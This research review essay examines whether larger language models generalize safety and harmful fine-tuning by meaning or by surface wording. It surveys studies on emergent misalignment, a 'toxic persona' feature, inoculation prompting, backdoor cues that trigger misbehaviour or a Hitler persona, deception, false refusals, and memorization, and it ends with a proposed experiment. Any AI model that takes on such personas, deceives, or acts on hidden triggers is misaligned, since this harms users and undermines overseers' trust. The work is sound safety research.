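The best later support for the trend comes from Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They compared two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, pretrained on the same text. For each model, they ranked 5 million passages by their influence on its answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. Both models answered the same 20 questions about the slope of a line through two points.

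A passage that influenced one slope question tended to influence others with different numbers. This correlation was strongest in the larger model and mostly disappeared for control questions that looked similar but required no reasoning. The models therefore seem to have learned a procedure from the passages instead of looking up answers, although the formatting of the steps explains some of the correlation.

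Passages that showed how to calculate a slope were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger one. The larger model drew on fewer of these passages (8, against 18 for the smaller model), but they appeared in its rankings more often (51 times against 38). It seems to have reused the same few explanations across more questions, as one would expect of a model that generalizes more abstractly.

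Both models depended less on individual passages when reasoning than when recalling facts. This difference was greater in the larger model, even when Ruis and colleagues considered only the questions that both models had answered. The 500 most influential passages contained the answer to 30% of the larger model's factual questions, against 55% of the smaller model's, but the larger model's questions were more obscure, so this gap is weak evidence about the effect of size.

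These results make it less likely that the trend was specific to Anthropic's models or to a few striking queries. But they cover only two model sizes and simple mathematics, and passages that influenced one kind of calculation mostly did not influence others. A method for finding slopes is also much narrower than a principle such as refusing to help with intrusion.

The study is partly relevant to safety training. Ruis and colleagues took answers from fine-tuned models but traced them only to pretraining text. They left out the fine-tuning data because earlier work suggested that fine-tuning mainly strengthens abilities a model already has. In a separate check, they removed influential examples from a 7-billion-parameter model's fine-tuning data, and its accuracy fell more than when they removed random examples. The method can therefore work on fine-tuning data, but they did not use it on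 such data to compare models of different sizes.

### Wording still matters after fine-tuning

*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) also tests whether models separate meaning from wording, but does so by comparing their internal representations of sentences. It uses sets of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shares many words with the original but means something else. A model passes if its representations of the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor.

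Models failed this test at every depth of the network, though less often in the later layers. In Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, fine-tuning to follow instructions made little difference in the first half of the network and helped more in the second. On the harder of two benchmarks, failures remained common even in the later layers. Models trained specifically to compare meanings also struggled when the only change was to an attribute, such as a colour, or a relation, such as who did what to whom.

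Rizwan and colleagues suggest that these habits come from pretraining, because next-word prediction rewards attention to words that often accompany the right answer. They cite work that raised this concern before the influence results, including Bandel and colleagues (2022). They also found that editing a fact in a model's parameters affected its responses to prompts that shared words with the edited one but differed in meaning. Safety training also changes parameters, so its effects could spread in the same way.

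The researchers did not compare model sizes, so their results don't contradict a trend towards abstraction in larger models. The results show that fine-tuning leaves much of a model's sensitivity to wording in place. They also complicate the earlier finding that abstract influence is concentrated in the middle layers, since the models tested were often worst at separating meaning from wording in those layers. Both findings could be true, because the researchers measured the distance between sentence representations, while the earlier finding is about the effect of changing a layer's parameters.

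Behavioural evidence has to come from experiments that vary model size and use safety data, such as the one with guard models. These experiments don't use influence estimates, so they avoid that method's limits, but they can't show which training examples caused the larger models' gains.

### Influence measured on fine-tuning data

Researchers have begun to trace models' behaviour to fine-tuning examples. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing model sizes, but it covers harmful training. The researchers fine-tuned 11 models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on bad advice about cars, careers or education, and all 11 became more broadly misaligned.

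Some examples contributed much more to misalignment than others. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the career advice gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing the most influential fifth of the examples and retraining lowered this to about 40%, while removing the least influential fifth raised it to nearly 55%. One of the most influential examples told someone to explain a career break by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency, and one of the least influential recommended a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience.

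The rankings of which examples mattered often differed between models. On the car advice dataset, the correlation between two models' rankings was usually between 0.3 and 0.6, compared with 0.75 to 0.85 for two training runs of the same model. On the other two datasets, some correlations were negative. Rankings from one model were still useful for filtering another's data, but how well they transferred didn't depend on size in any simple way. Even if small and large models respond similarly to whole datasets, as Khaddaj and colleagues found, they may learn from different examples in those datasets.

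Paulo and colleagues did not test whether larger models drew on more abstract similarities, and their data would have made this difficult to test. Every example in a dataset was bad advice on the same subject in much the same format, so almost any two were similar in both wording and meaning. Clearly wrong and overconfident advice tended to be more influential, but those traits explained only part of the difference in how influential examples were.

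In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used influence functions to predict which fine-tuning examples would strengthen or weaken safety refusals in a 7-billion-parameter model. They then changed a small share of the fine-tuning examples (2.5% in their main experiments) and retrained the model. In the table, higher scores are better, and a low XSTest score indicates more false refusals.

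| Change before retraining | Harmful jailbreak prompts | XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.792 | 0.516 |
| Double the weight of examples that should strengthen refusals | 0.779 | 0.536 |
| Delete examples that should weaken refusals | 0.784 | 0.516 |
| Rewrite the answers in "strengthening" examples to encourage refusal | 0.880 | 0.252 |
| Rewrite the answers in random examples in the same way | 0.795 | 0.504 |

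The influence estimates predicted that the first two changes would improve the score on harmful prompts, but it fell slightly after both. Influence functions are supposed to predict this kind of change, so this failure is a serious problem for applying them to safety data. Doubling or removing an example's weight is a much larger change than the tiny one in the formula, which could explain the failure. But the researchers also tried other weights in a related experiment on unanswerable questions and found no consistent pattern.

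The estimates were still useful for choosing which examples to change, since rewriting the answers in the selected examples had a much larger effect than rewriting those in random ones. This is partly reassuring, because Grosse and colleagues relied mainly on which passages ranked highest. But the rewritten answers also halved the XSTest score, so some of the apparent gain in safety probably came from a general tendency to refuse. Luo and colleagues used four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters for the unanswerable questions, but only one model for safety.

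*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) describes a method that may be better suited to studying principles. It first summarises a model's refusal behaviour as a policy over interpretable internal features, then estimates how training on one request and answer would change that policy. This could show whether an example strengthened a feature for intrusion or one for the word "hack". Kowal and colleagues similarly trace a concept, such as "evil", instead of a particular response. In their tests on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, this worked best for finding the fine-tuning examples that caused misalignment.

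### From pretraining to safety training

Some of the pretraining trend probably carries over to safety training, because fine-tuning largely works with features that a model already has. If a large model has a concept of breaking into someone's account, training on a single refusal can link refusing to that concept. A small model without the concept can only link refusing to something simpler, such as a word.

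But a model that has an abstract concept won't necessarily use it. If every harmful example contains the word "hack", a feature that detects that word fits the training data as well as the concept of harm does. Pretraining text is so varied that simple word matching often fails, which pushes the model to learn something better. A few thousand similar refusals may not create that pressure. This could explain why the variety and reasoning in safety data made so much difference in the experiments on training content.

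Influence results are even harder to apply to reinforcement learning, because the influence formula assumes a fixed set of training texts. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers as it learns, so removing one example could change all the later answers. An estimate based on a fixed dataset would miss that effect.

The influence results therefore support a prediction about safety training, but they don't yet show that it is true. To test it in a single model family with identical safety training at every size, researchers could measure how much each safety example influenced refusals of reworded, translated and agent-based requests, then fit an equation such as:

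*influence = a + b × shared words + c × shared principle*

If larger models generalize safety training more abstractly, *c* should grow relative to *b* as size increases. For the equation to separate the two, the data would need examples that share words but not a principle, and the reverse. It would also need harmless lookalikes, as in the email-hacking example.

Retraining could then check the estimates. Removing the examples that share only a principle with the test requests should harm a large model's performance more than a small one's, while removing those that share only words should harm the small model's more. Retraining takes far less compute for fine-tuning than for pretraining, because fine-tuning datasets are small. Paulo and colleagues already retrained their models 12 times for each filtered dataset, varying the random starting points and the order of the examples.

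## Whether failures at scale come from surface learning or from the wrong abstract lesson

Larger models sometimes pick up harmful lessons more readily, and the question of whether a model learns wording or meaning applies to these lessons too. After GPT-4o learned to write insecure code, it also praised Nazis, even though the training examples and the test questions had hardly any words in common. It looks more like the model generalized the wrong lesson than like it failed to generalize.

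If that is what happens in large models, the trends towards abstraction and broader misbehaviour could be the same trend. If large models are instead better at attaching bad behaviour to incidental features of the text, increasing their size also strengthens surface learning.

### Two readings and their predictions

On the surface reading, the model ties the bad behaviour to things that accompanied it in training, such as a format, a phrase or the length of the answers. On the abstract reading, it infers something general that would explain the examples, for instance that the assistant doesn't mind harming people. The two readings predict different results:

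| Test after harmful training | Surface reading | Abstract reading |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated question in the training format | Misbehaves | Format makes no difference |
| New subject, few shared words | Behaves well | Misbehaves |
| Same bad answers in training, but with an innocent explanation | Misbehaves as much as before | Misbehaves less |
| Training on bad answers about different subjects | Different changes inside the model | Many of the same changes |

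A model with a persistent backdoor may have memorized the exact cue, in which case a different cue should not trigger the backdoor. Or it may have learned a general rule, such as "misbehave when the prompt contains something odd", in which case other odd strings might trigger it too.

### A villain inside the model

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) examined GPT-4o's internals to find what lesson it had learned from fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the model on insecure code and on bad advice in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with about 6,000 examples per subject. Every set of bad advice made the model broadly misaligned on 44 test questions, while training on correct answers to the same requests did not.

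The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into features, only a few of which are active at once. Theirs had 2.1 million features. They compared each feature's activity before and after harmful fine-tuning and kept the 1,000 that had increased most. To find out which of these affected behaviour, they added each one to the original model's internal activity and subtracted it from that of the misaligned models. Ten stood out because adding them caused misalignment and subtracting them reduced it.

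The strongest feature was most active on speech by morally questionable characters in the pretraining text, so the researchers call it the "toxic persona" feature. The increase in its activation separated every misaligned model from every aligned one, whatever the subject of the training data, as the abstract reading predicts.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many kinds of characters in pretraining. A villain is more likely than a helpful mechanic to give dangerous advice about brakes. On their account, training on such advice strengthens the villain character because that makes the training answers more probable. The model then also becomes more likely to express a villain's views on crime and power.

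A reinforcement learning experiment gave further support. When the researchers rewarded OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers, it too became misaligned, even though the reward was a single number and gave it no text showing bad behavior to copy. Its written reasoning sometimes referred to taking on another character, such as a "bad boy" persona.

The persona feature also became more active before the model's behaviour changed. This increase was already present when 5% of the training examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Visible misalignment required about 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code.

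However, several of the ten features concern sarcasm, satire or fan fiction, which are partly matters of style rather than character. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses a test that separates persona from style. It also identifies the persona directions before any harmful fine-tuning and compares them with random directions, which makes it less likely that the persona is just a description of the finished model.

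Harmful datasets also don't all teach the same lesson. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, models trained on obviously bad advice gave more absurd answers, while those trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control. Domingues and colleagues compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the standard eight questions about misalignment. In 68% of the pairs, the models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of eight kinds of bad behaviour, most often deception. If models all learned a single "evil" lesson and differed only in how strongly they learned it, pairs with identical scores would not have such different profiles.

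Wang and colleagues did not vary model size. They cite work by Turner and colleagues that produced emergent misalignment in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, but we can't tell from that result whether such small models learn it through the same kind of persona.

### Changing what the examples imply

If a model infers bad intentions from its training examples, giving an innocent explanation for them should limit what it learns, even when the answers stay the same. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding an instruction to the training examples and removing it after training.

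The simplest experiment trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally, the model learned both habits. When each training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. The instruction already accounted for the Spanish, so training put less pressure on the model to make Spanish a general habit.

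The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When tested without the instruction, the model was much less misaligned than one trained on the same code alone, but it still wrote insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a fall in misalignment from about 20% to 3% for the smaller GPT-4.1-mini.

One instruction that prevented misalignment described a model that writes code for users and often makes subtle errors. A placebo that kept much of the wording but left out the errors did not prevent misalignment, so the instruction's meaning mattered, as the abstract reading predicts. Exact words also had some effect, since instructions that mentioned "malice" worked better than those that mentioned only being "evil".

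The same general instruction also worked on a dataset in which the assistant expresses unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on these answers caused some broad misalignment, while training on popular tastes did not. Surface learning doesn't easily explain this because the data contains no harmful answers to copy. Tan and colleagues think the model perceives bad intent in the answers, though it could also have learned a more general habit of being contrary.

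To study backdoors, the researchers mixed 6,000 examples of insecure code, each with a special cue in the request, with 6,000 examples of secure code without the cue. An instruction that the assistant is evil "only when an unusual token is in the user prompt" largely prevented the cue from triggering broad misalignment, even though the instruction didn't name the cue. Instructions that mentioned only evil, or only unusual behaviour, were much less effective. The model could evidently connect the cue with a general description of it, which is hard to explain if the model had only memorized the exact cue. But the researchers did not test whether other unusual strings would trigger an ordinary backdoor, which would be more direct evidence that the model had learned a rule.

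A partial replication used Qwen2.5 7B for the language experiments and Qwen2.5 32B for the misalignment experiments, so it doesn't compare model sizes.

### Abstract lessons behind surface cues

Inoculation doesn't remove everything the model has learned. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied models that seemed safe after inoculation or after training that included good examples. Misbehaviour returned when the test questions resembled the training data:

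| Training | Cue added to unrelated questions | What the cue shares with training | Misaligned answers with cue | Without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, recipes of which 20% were poisonous fish dishes | One question is about a fishing trip instead of a road trip | Subject | 8.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% good chat | Answer as a Python string | Format | 22.3% | Under 0.4% |
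| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | A note that the answer is for a class | Stated purpose | 7.1% | Near 0% |

The fish result is closer to semantic generalization, since a similar question about making money in the maritime industry also produced misaligned answers (4.3%), despite sharing little wording with a recipe. The Python result is closer to surface generalization, because a format has nothing to do with whether an answer is harmful. But the answers themselves went far beyond insecure code, so a model's behavior can be abstract even when the cue that triggers it is superficial.

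A dataset by Betley and colleagues, from their late-2025 work on unexpectedly broad generalization, shows the same combination more clearly. It mixes 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 in which the assistant's answers match facts about Hitler's life, such as a liking for Wagner. Each of those 90 questions also asks for the answer in an unusual format. After this training, GPT-4.1 normally behaves well, but when a prompt asks for that format, it can answer as Hitler and become broadly misaligned. The model made an abstract inference by combining scattered facts into an identity, but it tied that identity to a surface feature, the requested format.

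Dubiński and colleagues tried to inoculate GPT-4.1 against this with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without an instruction at test time, most of the inoculated models rarely or never called themselves Hitler, even when asked for the special format, while models without inoculation did so 31% of the time. But repeating the training instruction at test time raised the inoculated models' rate to nearly 100%, and "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also produced substantial rates. A model that relied on the meaning of the training instruction should have treated these two instructions as opposites.

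The results varied widely between training runs, and with a different inoculation instruction, only close copies of that instruction brought the persona back. When GPT-4.1 learned to tell obvious lies from answers it had written itself, an instruction with the opposite meaning no longer triggered misalignment. The exact training instruction still did in 11.6% of answers, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers. Using the model's own answers narrowed the range of instructions that triggered misalignment without any change in model size, which fits the view that training content matters more than size.

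Dubiński and colleagues also used DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B, but did not compare sizes within a model family. Their results therefore cannot show whether larger models rely less on such cues or learn more of them.

### Length, timing and other complications

A surface feature can make safety training look more effective than it is. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed enough to reverse the misalignment caused by the risky advice, and the model stayed safe when risky training resumed. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched their lengths, the risky advice could misalign the model again.

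This means that a quick recovery is weak evidence about what a model learned, unless researchers control for features such as answer length. It doesn't show that the original misalignment was only a matter of length. Wang and colleagues had also reported a quick recovery, after about 120 examples of secure code, and found that correct health advice worked nearly as well. The change of subject makes copying an unlikely explanation, but it would still be useful to repeat the test with answers of matched length.

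Another clue is when a model becomes untruthful relative to when it learns to write insecure code. If it first learned "be deceptive" and then wrote insecure code as a special case, it should become untruthful before it learns the coding skill or at the same time. Schreiber and Goldstein call this pattern "generalize-first". In the other pattern, "solve-then-generalize", the model learns the task and becomes untruthful only with further training.

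Of 13 training runs on insecure code that made models less truthful, 11 followed the second pattern. In one of the other two, the base version of DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned only 5.9% of the task when its truthfulness began to decline, but in another run the same model learned the whole task first. Llama 3.1 70B also showed both patterns. Since size was the same within each pair of runs, chance differences in training can evidently determine whether a model learns the task or becomes less truthful first.

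### Larger models also memorize more

Evidence that large models learn abstract lessons does not rule out better memory for exact text, because the two can improve together. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave four GPT-Neo models, with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, the beginnings of passages from their training data. They counted a passage as memorized if the model reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly.

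Each tenfold increase in model size raised the share of memorized passages by 19 percentage points. The sample contained unusually many repeated passages, so the trend is more informative than the absolute rates. The researchers also tested GPT-2 models, which were trained on different text, to see how many continuations a model could guess. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. GPT-2's score also did not grow with size in the same way, so better guessing cannot explain the trend.

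In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) found a similar rise in memorization with size across six model families of up to 32 billion parameters. In the Pythia family, ordinary prose rose from 5.5% of memorized sequences at 1 billion parameters to 8.6% at 12 billion, while most of the rest was code and other highly structured text. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models remember more prose because they understand it better. If so, some exact memorization depends on understanding, and the two cannot be fully separated in natural text.

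Random data avoids this problem. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (Nguyen, Norman and Reddy, 2026) trained small models on sequences of 100 random zeros and ones. Their capacity grew in proportion to parameter count, at roughly half a bit to one bit per parameter. Larger models also needed fewer repetitions, although the sequences had no meaning to exploit.

All the models became faster at memorizing with practice. When new sequences replaced the original ones halfway through training, the models learned the second set faster than the first. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, could learn some new sequences after seeing them once.

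A larger model could therefore learn a nonsense backdoor cue from fewer examples without learning any rule about when to misbehave. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), which compares models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, also reports that larger ones need fewer repetitions to memorize text. So faster learning from harmful examples could come from either surface learning or the wrong abstract lesson.

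### An experiment that would separate them

This experiment, like the proposed test of influence estimates on safety data, needs one model family trained identically at every size, and examples that vary shared wording and shared meaning independently. But it would measure behaviour directly, and researchers would train one set of model copies on safe examples and another on harmful ones. The largest model should have more than 200 billion parameters, because emergent misalignment from insecure code may become consistent only above that size.

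For the safety training on email break-ins, the simplest version has four kinds of test prompt:

| Prompt | Shared wording, *W* | Shared meaning, *M* |
|---|---|---|
| "How do I hack my boss's email password?" | 1 | 1 |
| "How do I stop people trying to hack my email password?" | 1 | 0 |
| "My ex locked me out. How can I read her messages anyway?" | 0 | 1 |
| "How long should bread dough rise?" | 0 | 0 |

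Transfer is the change in behaviour that training causes on each kind of prompt, here the rise in the refusal rate. We can write it as a weighted sum of the two overlaps:

*transfer = a + w(N) × W + m(N) × M*

The constant *a* captures any change that affects all prompts, such as a general tendency to refuse. Both weights can change with the number of parameters, *N*:

*w(N) = w₀ + w₁ log₁₀(N / N₀)*

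*m(N) = m₀ + m₁ log₁₀(N / N₀)*

If *N₀* is 1 billion, *w₀* and *m₀* are the weights for a 1-billion-parameter model, and *w₁* and *m₁* are the changes for each tenfold increase in size. With invented numbers and *a* = 0, the three views predict patterns like these:

| View | Wording weight at 1B, 10B, 100B | Meaning weight at 1B, 10B, 100B |
|---|---|---|
| Size brings abstraction | 0.60, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.20, 0.45, 0.70 |
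| Size strengthens whatever is taught | 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 |
| Content matters more: examples without reasons | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 |
| Content matters more: examples with reasons | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 |

In the first row, *w₁* is −0.20 and *m₁* is 0.25. As the model grows from 1 to 100 billion parameters, extra refusals rise from 20 to 70 percentage points for reworded harmful requests and fall from 60 to 20 for harmless lookalikes. In the second row, both kinds of refusal become more common. In the last two rows, the weights shift with the examples but not with model size.

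A test with only the first kind of prompt would miss most of this. It measures transfer as *w* + *m*, which is 0.80 for both the 1-billion-parameter model in the first row and the 100-billion-parameter model in the second.

The copies with harmful training would settle the second disagreement. In these copies, transfer means the rise in harmful answers. If *w* grows with model size, larger models are tying bad behaviour more closely to surface features, whereas if *m* grows, they are applying the wrong abstract lesson more widely. If *m* grows after both kinds of training, that would support the first view and part of the second, since larger models would then be applying both good and bad lessons more widely based on meaning.

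Given Dubiński and colleagues' results, researchers should also record whether the bad answers resemble those in training, because the equation describes only the prompts. Otherwise, broad misbehaviour triggered by a format would look like simple copying. Researchers could also add a *W* × *M* term to detect lessons that a model applies mainly when wording and meaning both match.

Real prompts would need values between 0 and 1. *W* could be estimated from shared vocabulary and format, and *M* from human ratings. Another possible measure is the similarity between the activity that training prompts and test prompts produce inside a model. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that when this activity was more similar, fine-tuning tended to shift it in more similar ways. But this similarity would itself change with model size, so it should only supplement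 the human ratings.

#### Checking what each model could do beforehand

Researchers would have to test every model on every prompt before training, for the same reason that Clymer and colleagues measured differential elicitation. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) studied models that predict people's choices in psychology experiments. After fine-tuning, larger models had almost no advantage on familiar experiments. They were still clearly better on new ones, but by about as much as before fine-tuning.

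Researchers should report each change as Domingues and colleagues did, both in percentage points and as a share of the largest change still possible for that model. If the two measures show different effects of model size, the experiment is inconclusive about that effect.

For the harmful training, the models should also start out about equally safe, because Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with better initial alignment lost more of it, even after accounting for size. Researchers should also test general ability afterwards, because a damaged model can give bad answers without having learned a bad lesson. Domingues and colleagues flag any model whose misalignment rises while its ability falls by more than five percentage points.

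#### Checking for training past convergence

As in the experiments on emergent misalignment, large models may learn the task sooner and so spend more of a fixed training run continuing to train after learning it. For example, a large model might learn the task by step 8 and a small one by step 32.

Researchers could compare the models at those two points and again after five times as much training, at steps 40 and 160. If *m* is higher for the large model at both points, extra training cannot explain the difference. If the small model catches up by step 160, most of the apparent effect of size came from training for too long.

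Adding a few random strings to the training data would provide a similar check on memory. The strings have no meaning, so a model's recall of them shows how quickly it memorizes. If *w* and recall both rise with model size, better memory could explain the stronger surface learning, but it would not explain a rise in *m*.
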